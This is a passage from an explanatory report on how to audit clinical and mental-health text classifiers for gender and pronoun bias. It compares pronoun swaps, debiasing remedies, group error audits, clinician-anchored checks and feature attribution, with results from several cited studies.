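The first sum is the ordinary training loss, where $J$ is large when the score $f(x)$ is far from the correct label $y$. In the second sum, $g(x)$ is the logit, or log-odds, of the score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the edited versions $x'$ of the text, each equally likely. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much equal treatment counts compared with correct labels.

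In the running example, the scores of 0.44 and 0.57 correspond to logits of −0.24 and 0.28, so the pair adds a penalty of 0.52 to the total loss when $\lambda = 1$. If the woman is depressed, the ordinary loss for the third-person version is $-\ln 0.44$, or 0.82, so the penalty is large enough to affect what the classifier learns. The penalty is zero whether both scores end up at 0.44 or at 0.57, so only the labels can move them towards the right answer.

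The table below shows the effect on the toxicity classifier. The gaps are average score differences between versions of harmless comments. The last column shows the average difference between identity groups in the share of toxic comments the classifier caught.

| Method | Gap for words used in training | Gap for other identity words | Difference in toxic comments caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 |
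| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 |

Blindness and logit pairing almost eliminated the gap for the words used in training, and no method noticeably changed how well the classifier ranked comments overall. But the benefit hardly extended to other identity words. A health classifier trained to treat "she" and "I" alike might therefore still change its prediction when the text says "my mum" or "the patient" instead.

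The two methods that reduced the gap most also made toxic comment detection less equal between groups. With $\lambda = 5$, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments containing identity words that the original classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the authors judged that in 27 of the 83 cases, the two versions of the comment deserved different answers. In those cases, logit pairing had trained the classifier to ignore a word that mattered.

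A classifier can also give two sentences the same score and be wrong about both. Blindness gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same score, 0.61. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged both harmless sentences, while the original had flagged only the first. Logit pairing with $\lambda = 5$ gave both 0.14, which is what a developer would want. Both methods have a flip rate of zero on this pair, so the flip rate does not show which one classified the sentences correctly.

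Novikova and Shkaruta tried a remedy that targeted symptoms instead of pronouns. They took sentences from the tests on which their classifiers had done worst, such as "I feel tired all the time", and added them to the training texts. RoBERTa's F1 score on tweets then rose from 11.8% to 65.7% when the rest of its training data came from interviews, and from 44.5% to 69.0% when it came from other tweets. But 1,303 of the 2,476 test tweets came from depressed users, so a program that flagged every tweet would also score 69.0%. The classifiers may have learned little more than to flag tweets more often.

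### Neutral wording in children's notes

Ive and colleagues tested a similar remedy on real clinical notes with known diagnoses. They trained five models, each for a different age between 5 and 15, to predict anxiety disorders from notes that staff at a Cincinnati children's hospital had written before the diagnosis. The data contained equal numbers of children with and without anxiety. On average, the rate of missed anxiety cases was 9 percentage points higher for girls than for boys.

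To neutralise the wording, the researchers replaced names with labels such as "person1" and changed "she" and "he" to "they". A separate remedy removed the 20% of sentences that contained the least distinctive vocabulary. They retrained the models each time. These are the averages across the five ages:

| Training notes | Anxious girls missed | Anxious boys missed | False alarms, girls | False alarms, boys |
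|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 36% | 36% | 37% |
| Neutral names and pronouns | 54% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Least distinctive sentences removed | 42% | 36% | 38% | 44% |

With neutral wording, the gap between girls and boys grew slightly, and the models missed more anxious children of both sexes, although they also raised fewer false alarms. This may not be a fair test of the method, because Ive and colleagues neutralised only the training notes. The test notes still contained names, "she" and "he", so the models were tested on words that were missing from their training. A developer who neutralises the training texts should do the same to every text that the tool receives later.

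Ive and colleagues report that removing sentences reduced the gap by 27%, while removing the same number at random made no consistent difference. The gap shrank in the models for ages 5, 8 and 15, but it grew from 8 to 14 percentage points at age 10 and grew slightly at age 12. Removing the sentences also led to more false alarms among boys.

The differences between the notes help explain why pronouns weren't the main problem. Notes about boys were about 500 words longer and more often came from specialist departments such as neurology, while notes about girls came mostly from general, developmental and behavioural paediatrics. Changing the pronouns leaves these differences in place, so it can't correct them, and a pronoun-swap check wouldn't have found them.

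### Removing weights linked to gender

People's speech can also reveal their gender when they are talking about something else. Sheng and colleagues studied dementia classifiers that read transcripts of people describing a picture or talking about their lives. Most of the transcripts are in the first person, so changing "she" to "they" would do little to hide the speaker's gender.

The Dual Filter method starts with two copies of the same language model, one trained to detect dementia and the other to predict gender. Training adjusts numbers in each copy called weights. The researchers find the weights that changed most in both copies and set them to zero in the dementia classifier, which should disable the parts that carry information about gender.

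One test deliberately used training data in which men with dementia outnumbered women with dementia five to one, and test data in which the ratio was reversed. A classifier that had learned to associate men with dementia would do badly on this test. At first, the false-alarm rates for healthy women and men differed by 22 percentage points. Removing 10% of the classifier's weights reduced the difference to 3 points. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of detection in which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.82 to 0.80.

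This is a good trade-off, but the evidence for it is thin. The picture descriptions came from only 290 people, and the researchers had to reuse many transcripts to create the imbalances they wanted. Some of the weights that help detect dementia are also linked to gender, so removing too many gender-linked weights harms detection. Sheng and colleagues compared false alarms but not missed cases, and a clinic would need to know about both.

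A developer could adapt the method to grammatical person by training the second copy to tell self-reports from informant reports. Nobody seems to have tried this on a health classifier. The method would probably remove more than information about grammatical person, since patients and nurses also write about different things.

### Averaging over several versions

Developers who can't retrain a tool can change how they use it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model writes a version of each text for every value of the attribute, and the tool's scores for all the versions are averaged. In the running example, the average of 0.44 and 0.57 is 0.505. The tool would give this score whichever version it received, so swapping the pronouns could no longer change the prediction.

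They tested the method on biographies of attorneys and paralegals. They trained six models on data in which gender almost always predicted occupation, and reversed that pattern in the test data. In one set of experiments, the models ranked a random pair of biographies correctly only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Averaging the predictions for a male and a female version of each biography raised this to 94.5%, as good as training on balanced data. Without the artificial training data, averaging raised it only from 76% to 79%, which is probably closer to what most developers can expect.

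The theory behind the method also gives a useful estimate of how a flip can arise. If $s$ is the form of the text, such as "I" or "she", and $f^*(x)$ is the best score that ignores the form, then

$$\text{logit}\, f(x_s) = \text{logit}\, f^*(x) + \lambda(s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{depressed})}{P(s \mid \text{not depressed})}$$

where $x_s$ is the text written in form $s$ and the probabilities refer to the training data. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in logit pairing.) The form adds a constant to the log-odds, which is positive if that form is more common in texts about depressed people. In the running example, the difference between "I" and "she" is 0.52. A classifier could have learned this from training data in which 50% of the texts about depressed people and 37% of the others were in the first person. The imbalance doesn't have to be large to move a borderline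 case across the threshold.

Averaging keeps people in the right order but makes the scores less accurate as probabilities. In the experiments just described, the average error in the probabilities was about twice as large as with balanced training (0.151 against 0.078). A clinic that switches to averaged scores therefore has to choose a new threshold, preferably using people with known diagnoses. It also has to produce and score at least two versions of every text, and mistakes in the rewriting affect patients' results as well as audits.

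Using another model may be simpler. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes an experiment in which a researcher changed only the gendered words in 617 real care records and asked language models to summarise them. Summaries from Google's Gemma described the same facts in terms of cognitive decline and fracture risk for men, but emotional sensitivity and anxiety for women. Summaries from Meta's Llama 3 did not show this difference. A developer choosing between models can run such a comparison before buying or training anything.

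### When equal answers would lose information

All these remedies assume that the edited words shouldn't affect the answer. Matton and colleagues say their method works only if the edit leaves everything relevant to the correct label unchanged. For a tool that screens writers, changing "I have panic attacks" to "He has panic attacks" breaks this condition, so averaging the two scores would do the same harm as training the tool to treat the two sentences alike.

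Hiding pronouns could remove some useful information even from a tool that assesses the person described. In the therapy messages that Ren and colleagues studied, the way people used "I" seemed to hold some information about depression, even when the researchers analysed only messages containing the word. The loss would probably be small because the surrounding words hold much of the same information.

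Gender can also matter. Ive and colleagues distinguish differences with a biological cause, which a tool should keep, from differences that arise because staff write about girls and boys differently, but editing words can't separate the two.

For grammatical person, the clinic can instead keep the information by recording who wrote each text and using a separate threshold for informant reports. In the example with 10,000 people, it could lower that threshold until the specificity falls from 94% to 90%, the same as for self-reports. If the scores of depressed and healthy people follow bell curves of equal width, the sensitivity would rise from 65% to about 75%. The tool would then miss about 204 depressed people instead of 280, but it would produce 368 more false alarms. It would still miss 44 more depressed people than it does with self-reports, and finding them would require either better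 informant reports or a tool that makes better use of those reports.

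## How the check compares with other bias audits

To set a separate threshold for informant reports, a clinic has to know how often the tool is wrong about the people in them, which a pronoun swap can't measure. Auditors of health software also use other methods, and a tool can pass one of these audits and fail another. They swap the patient's gender, compare error rates between groups of real people, ask clinicians to judge the same edited texts, or work out which words drive a prediction.

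### Gender swaps in clinical text

A gender swap keeps the text in the third person, so it tests gender more cleanly than changing "she" to "I" does.

Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah tried the pronoun swap on notes from a Boston hospital's intensive care unit in *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on patient phenotyping* (2023). Physicians and researchers had labelled the notes for depression, alcohol abuse, substance abuse and other psychiatric disorders. Each classifier averaged the embeddings of all the words in a note and predicted one condition from the result. Four sets of embeddings and four conditions made 16 classifiers. Swapping words such as "he" and "she" changed between 0% and 14% of predictions, depending on the classifier.

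The worst case was a classifier for alcohol abuse, which changed its answer on 30 of 210 notes. There was no paraphrase control, so some of these flips may be ordinary instability. The direction of the flips is more informative than their number, since all eight classifiers for alcohol and substance abuse flagged the male versions more often. A likely reason is that the training data for each of these conditions had 50 positive notes about men and only 10 about women.

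Sogancioglu and colleagues then tried counterfactual augmentation, which adds gender-swapped copies of the notes to the training data. This cut the share of changed predictions to between 0% and 2%. The classifiers' F1 scores fell by at most 0.05, and many rose. Removing the gender words from the training notes was much less reliable. With one set of embeddings, it raised the share of changed depression predictions from 4% to 25%. The test notes still contained "he" and "she", as in the paediatric anxiety study, and the embeddings of those words carried associations from the news articles they were trained on.

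The test notes included only three women with alcohol abuse, too few to tell whether the augmented classifiers had also become equally good at detecting it in women and men.

### A gender effect that appears only in unclear cases

The result of a swap can depend on which texts are used. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 short case descriptions and asked ten language models for the most likely diagnosis. Each description began with a sentence about the patient's gender, ethnicity, age, income, English and place of residence. Half of the cases were clear examples of anorexia nervosa, and the other half were ambiguous, with statements such as "weight reduction documented".

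The models diagnosed anorexia almost every time in the clear cases, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed it in 29.8% of answers about men and 17.5% of answers about women. This reverses the stereotype of anorexia as an illness of young women. Ethnicity mattered more than gender, with the models diagnosing depression in 24.8% of answers about white patients, 62% about Black patients and 71% about Latine patients.

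An auditor would have missed the bias by testing only textbook cases, and would have overestimated how often it affects ordinary patients by testing only ambiguous ones.

The study is less informative about pronouns, because the opening sentence gave the patient's gender and the descriptions called every patient "they". One result also looks odd, since the models never diagnosed depression in a white woman in 720 answers, but gave that diagnosis in about 43% of ambiguous cases overall. McCalla and colleagues report that the clinical text was identical within each matched pair, but a result this extreme is a good reason to check that it was the same in every group before relying on the sizes of the differences.

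### What the flip rates in emergency triage mean

The largest of these audits, *EQUITRIAGE*, had five language models assign emergency patients to one of five levels of urgency, using 9,346 pairs of cases based on real hospital records. Any change of level counted as a flip, and flip rates ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any rate above 5% as more than random variation.

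That limit was probably far too low for some of the models. The main experiment had no paraphrase control, and only Gemini-3-Flash answered a sample of identical questions twice. For the others, the best available check is the run with the patient's name, age and gender hidden, which left the two versions of a case nearly identical. These are the flip rates with and without that information:

| Model | Name, age and gender shown | Name, age and gender hidden |
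|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

The bottom three models changed their answers about as often, or more often, when there was almost nothing to react to. The most likely explanation is that they answer the same question inconsistently. The comparison is rough, because a model may also change its answer more often when it isn't given the patient's age. But Nemotron's 43.8%, the most striking number in the study, is very weak evidence of sensitivity to gender.

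A same-gender name swap points the same way. When the researchers replaced a name like Keisha with Aaliyah, DeepSeek changed 9.9% of its answers, compared with 11.0% when they changed only the gender. (They ran this test on Gemini too, but on a different company's servers from the original cases, which may have added flips of its own.)

The direction of DeepSeek's flips is much stronger evidence of bias than its overall flip rate, which is no higher than its ordinary inconsistency. When both name and gender changed, it rated the woman as less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man in about 3.8%. Random inconsistency should affect both equally, and it did once the name, age and gender were hidden. Among patients with chest pain, 91 flips disadvantaged the woman and 10 the man, so DeepSeek seems to treat women's chest pain as less urgent. That finding is specific enough for a developer to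 act on, for instance by having a nurse review every case of chest pain.

### Comparing errors in real people

In a group error audit, the auditor collects unaltered texts about people whose diagnoses are known, runs the classifier once on each, and compares sensitivity and specificity between groups. If the diagnoses are right and each group is large enough, the results show how the classifier's mistakes about real people differ between groups.

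Early audits of depression classifiers had trouble with both conditions. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, studied two sets of Twitter users who had or hadn't announced a depression diagnosis. In the smaller set, the classifier's F1 score was 0.77 for white women and 0.41 for women of colour. In the larger set, women of colour had the best score, 0.91, and men of colour the worst, 0.45. The audit found a large gap both times, but not for the same people. Small groups are one possible reason. Another is that a program had guessed the users' gender and race from their tweets, and such guesses were right only about 82% to 83% of the time in tests. (The main results used only guesses in which the program was highly confident.)

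An auditor who reports only the difference between groups can also mistake a decline in performance for progress. When Aguirre and colleagues trained the classifier on equal numbers from each group, the score for men of colour rose only from 0.45 to 0.48, while the score for white women fell from 0.84 to 0.69. The gap narrowed mainly because the classifier became worse for everyone else.

The study also compared how many of each person's tweets contained first-person words, including "we". In the smaller dataset, depressed users of colour didn't differ from other users of colour, which fits what Rai and colleagues later found for "I" among Black Facebook users.

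Sherman, Harrigian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Gender in Deploying Social Media-Based Mental Health*, avoided guessing gender by using Reddit users who had stated their own. They trained one depression classifier on men and one on women. Both scored higher on men (0.770 and 0.758) than on women (0.702 and 0.707). Since even the classifier trained on women did worse on women, adding more women to the training data may not be enough to close the gap.

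The labels were a weak point, though. Anyone who had posted in Reddit's depression community counted as depressed, but some of them were probably asking for advice about a partner or a child. If women did this more often than men, the classifiers would appear to make more mistakes about women than they really did. This again confuses the writer with the person with depression, but here the confusion affects the labels the auditor uses to judge the classifiers.

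### Small language models and large ones

A more recent audit used questionnaire scores instead of forum membership. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, tested two models on interview transcripts from 186 people, 42 of whom were depressed according to the eight-item Patient Health Questionnaire. One model was Mental-RoBERTa, a small language model trained on mental health text. The other was GPT-4o-mini, a larger general model from OpenAI, which received one solved example in its prompt. The specificities below aren't in the paper but follow from its other figures:

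| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-RoBERTa, sensitivity | 39% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini, sensitivity | 74% | 81% |
| Mental-RoBERTa, specificity | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini, specificity | 64% | 77% |

Junias and colleagues conclude that the larger model, GPT-4o-mini, has less gender bias than Mental-RoBERTa. Its gender gap in sensitivity is smaller, at 7 percentage points instead of 14. But it wrongly flagged about 36% of the healthy men and 23% of the healthy women, a gap of 13 points, while Mental-RoBERTa's gap was about 3. The paper calls its fairness measure equalized odds, but the measure compares only sensitivity and leaves out false alarms, which the usual definition includes. A clinic with few staff might prefer the smaller model's errors, unless it is more worried about missed cases.

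Neither comparison is very reliable. The data included 23 depressed women, so a gap of 7 points amounts to fewer than two of them. The paper's text describes the difference in GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity as statistically significant, but its table gives p = 0.070. The test also treats 20 repeated runs on the same people as the sample, so it can't show whether the gap would appear in other people.

For ethnicity, the groups were even smaller. Mental-RoBERTa missed every depressed Hispanic participant, but there were only three. It did best on white participants, while GPT-4o-mini did worst on them and best on African Americans. An audit of one model therefore doesn't show how another will treat the same groups, even when both do the same job on the same transcripts.

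Some of the prompts told GPT-4o-mini to look for first-person pronouns as a sign of depression, along with negative emotion words, repetition and other cues. With these instructions, sensitivity rose to 80% for men and 85% for women. The group figures can't show whether the pronouns contributed to the rise, but an auditor could test this by running a pronoun swap with and without the pronoun instruction in the prompt.

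### Two tools with opposite results

A classifier can pass every pronoun swap and still miss more cases in one group of patients than in another. For example, a depression classifier might ignore pronouns and flag a text only if it contains words for sadness, such as "hopeless" or "crying". Suppose a hospital tries it on notes about 100 depressed women and 100 depressed men. Such words appear in 80 of the women's notes but only 50 of the men's, because more of the men are irritable or drink heavily instead. The classifier's sensitivity is therefore 80% for women and 50% for men.

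Pronoun edits won't reveal this, because changing "she" to "I" or "he" alters nothing that the classifier uses. The scores don't change, so the flip rate is zero. The figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. McCalla and colleagues cite research showing that depressed men often have symptoms such as anger and substance use, which the usual criteria and questionnaires tend to miss.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose another classifier starts at zero, adds 0.1 for every symptom in the text and adds 0.2 if the text is in the first person. It flags scores of 0.5 or more. A clinic uses it on patients' diaries, which are all in the first person, so three symptoms are enough for a flag. Men and women in this clinic write about their symptoms in the same way. These are the numbers for each gender:

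| Symptoms in the diary | Depressed people | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 25 | 810 |
| Three or four | 40 | 80 |
| Five or more | 35 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is 75% and specificity is 90% for both genders, so a group error audit finds nothing wrong, but the tool fails the swap check badly. If the auditor rewrites the diaries with "she" or "he", the extra 0.2 disappears and a flag requires five symptoms. All 120 people with three or four symptoms then lose their flags, a flip rate of 12% with every flip in the same direction.

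The classifier's response to "I" doesn't put men or women at a disadvantage as long as every patient keeps a diary. But if the clinic starts accepting nurses' notes for patients who can't write, and those notes mention the same symptoms, sensitivity for these patients will be 35%. The pronoun swap reveals this problem before the classifier misses any of them. The group audit couldn't reveal it because none of the diaries described the patient in the third person.

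DeepSeek's results in *EQUITRIAGE* show a similar split on real data. The researchers checked whether each urgency level meant the same for women and men by comparing the share of patients at that level who were later admitted to hospital. Of the five models, DeepSeek leaned most strongly against women in the swap, but it tied for the best result on the admission check, where its largest gap between women and men was 1.3 percentage points. Both findings can hold because moving a few women in every hundred down a level may hardly change the admission rate at each level. A hospital that looked only at admission rates would have had no reason to examine how the model handled women with chest pain.

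### Asking clinicians to judge the same edits

Both kinds of swap depend on the assumption that the edit shouldn't change the answer. One way to test this assumption is to show the edited texts to clinicians. If the clinicians' verdicts stay the same while the tool's changes, it is harder to argue that the tool responded to something medically relevant.

*Sense and Sensitivity*, published in September 2026, did this with ten physicians and five language models. It used the same three questions as MedPerturb, about managing at home, seeing a clinician and further resources. Three physicians read each version of a case, and their majority verdict on the original served as the correct answer. The table gives the share of correct answers to the question about seeing a clinician:

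| | Original | Gender swapped | Gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 89.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.7% | 79.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.5% | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 82.8% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 70.1% | 69.8% | 65.9% |

The physicians were steadier than most of the models, and their true drop may be smaller than it looks. Each physician's own vote helped decide the correct answers for the originals, which inflates their 94.0% score there. Llama was about as steady as the physicians, and so was MedGemma after the swap, although MedGemma was often wrong on the originals. On the question about managing at home, GPT-4o did slightly better after the swap (87.2%, up from 85.2%).

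It is less clear that gender caused the models' errors. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen, removing the gender hurt performance about as much as reversing it. These models may have been reacting to the rewriting itself, which another language model did. The benchmark has no neutral paraphrase to rule this out. It shares a lead author with MedPerturb, where the gender effects largely disappeared once Yang and colleagues added matched paraphrases.

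To address the objection that an edit might have changed the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority verdict was the same before and after the edit. Averaged over the gender edits and two changes of tone, DeepSeek-R1 still lost 14.2 percentage points and Qwen 13.0, while GPT-4o and Llama lost about 3.5 each and the physicians gained 0.8.

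The researchers had to exclude roughly 10% to 23% of the gender-edited cases, depending on the edit and the question, because the physicians' majority verdict also changed. No physician read two versions of the same case, so some of these changes must be disagreements between doctors. The researchers could have found out how many by showing the unedited originals to a new set of physicians. Until someone does that, it isn't safe to assume that a 10% flip rate is worse than what a change of doctor would produce.

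Comparing the tool with clinicians would be more useful for a pronoun swap than for a gender swap, because it is unclear whether "I am worthless" and "she says she is worthless" deserve the same answer. One group of clinicians could read the first-person versions and another the third-person ones. If the clinicians also recommended more assessments for the first-person versions, the tool's higher rate might be sensible. Agreement with clinicians wouldn't prove that the tool is fair, though, because both could be wrong. *EQUITRIAGE* points out that human triage has a record of underrating women's symptoms.

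### Finding out which words matter

A feature-attribution audit estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. In a simple classifier, every word has a weight that the auditor can read directly. Sherman and colleagues did this and found that "I", "me" and "my" counted towards depression in both the men's and the women's classifier, while "my mum" counted towards depression in men and against it in women. The method's main advantage over a pronoun swap is that it can find cues the auditor didn't think to test, such as "my mum".

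More complex classifiers need an approximation. One common tool, LIME, repeatedly removes words from a text, records how the score changes and fits a simple model to the results. Sogancioglu and colleagues used it on a note about a depressed patient. The classifier's score was 0.51 with female pronouns and 0.48 with male ones, so it flagged the patient only when the note used female pronouns. LIME showed that both the pronouns and words related to depression had influenced the score. After training on gender-swapped copies, the classifier gave both versions 0.51.

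An attribution shows that a classifier uses a word, but not that using it is a mistake. The weight on "I" in the Reddit classifiers could reflect a sign of depression or just the way people write in certain communities. When words often occur together, the method may also split the credit between them somewhat arbitrarily. It therefore works best as a source of ideas that the auditor can then test by editing the text.

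### What researchers report and what regulators ask for

Most studies that build these classifiers mention bias, but few discuss it in depth. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, a review published by Bleuze, Fort and colleagues in August 2026, covers 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect mental health conditions in text, mostly depression in social media posts. Of these, 164 (82%) mentioned some issue of bias or clinical usefulness, usually to do with the data. Only 41 (20%) raised such issues for at least three of the five stages of a project, which run from choosing the problem to using the finished tool.

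These figures count what researchers wrote about, and writing a sentence on bias in the limitations section is much easier than running an audit. The share of studies that tested for unfairness is therefore probably well below 82%. None of the 52 articles in the older review broke down its results by demographic group, which suggests that the share may be very low.

Official rules for medical software give more weight to evidence about patients than to tests on edited sentences. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation based on clinical data, and the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's principles of good machine learning practice call for study participants and datasets that represent the intended patients. *EQUITRIAGE* also mentions HTI-1, a federal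 rule on algorithm transparency in health-record software. None of these requires a pronoun-swap check, though a developer could submit one as supporting evidence. Parts of the EU and US rules have been under revision since late 2025, so developers need to check which version is in force.

### Which audit to use

A pronoun swap needs no diagnoses, so a developer can run it on the first day of a project and again after every update. It also compares each text with an edited copy of itself. In a group audit, men's and women's notes may differ in length, department and severity of illness, and any of these could explain a gap in errors. In a swap, only the edit or instability in the classifier can change the prediction, so a developer can check both causes.

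The argument for group audits is that they measure the errors that harm patients, rather than changes in prediction after a swap. Only a comparison with real diagnoses can show that a tool misses half of the depressed men in a clinic. The comparison also includes errors from every cause, even causes that no one has thought of and those that a swap can't test, such as differences in how people describe their distress. However, it can take a long time to find enough diagnosed patients, and for small groups there may never be enough.

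A clinic that can run only one audit before relying on a tool should choose the group error audit, with self-reports and informant reports counted separately. A pronoun swap is the better choice for a developer who is still changing the tool, or who has found a gap between groups and wants to know whether pronouns contribute to it.

| Audit | What it needs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
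|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun swap ("she" to "I") | The tool, third-person texts, careful rewriting and matched paraphrases | Sensitivity to the combined change of gender cue, grammatical person and first-person words | Unequal errors that don't depend on pronouns; which prediction is wrong |
| Gender swap ("she" to "he") | The same, without cases in which gender is medically relevant | A consistent lean against one gender, and the kinds of case in which it occurs | Problems with grammatical person; differences in how men and women write or are described |
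| Group error audit | Texts about many people with reliable diagnoses in every group | Missed cases and false alarms among real patients | The cause of a gap; gaps in small groups; faults that appear only with a new kind of text |
| Clinician-anchored audit | Clinicians to judge the original and edited texts | Changes in the tool's answers that clinicians don't share | Biases that clinicians and the tool have in common; instability, unless there are paraphrases too |
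| Feature attribution | Access to the tool's weights, or many runs on altered texts | Unexpected words that influence a prediction | Whether using those words is justified; how many patients it harms |
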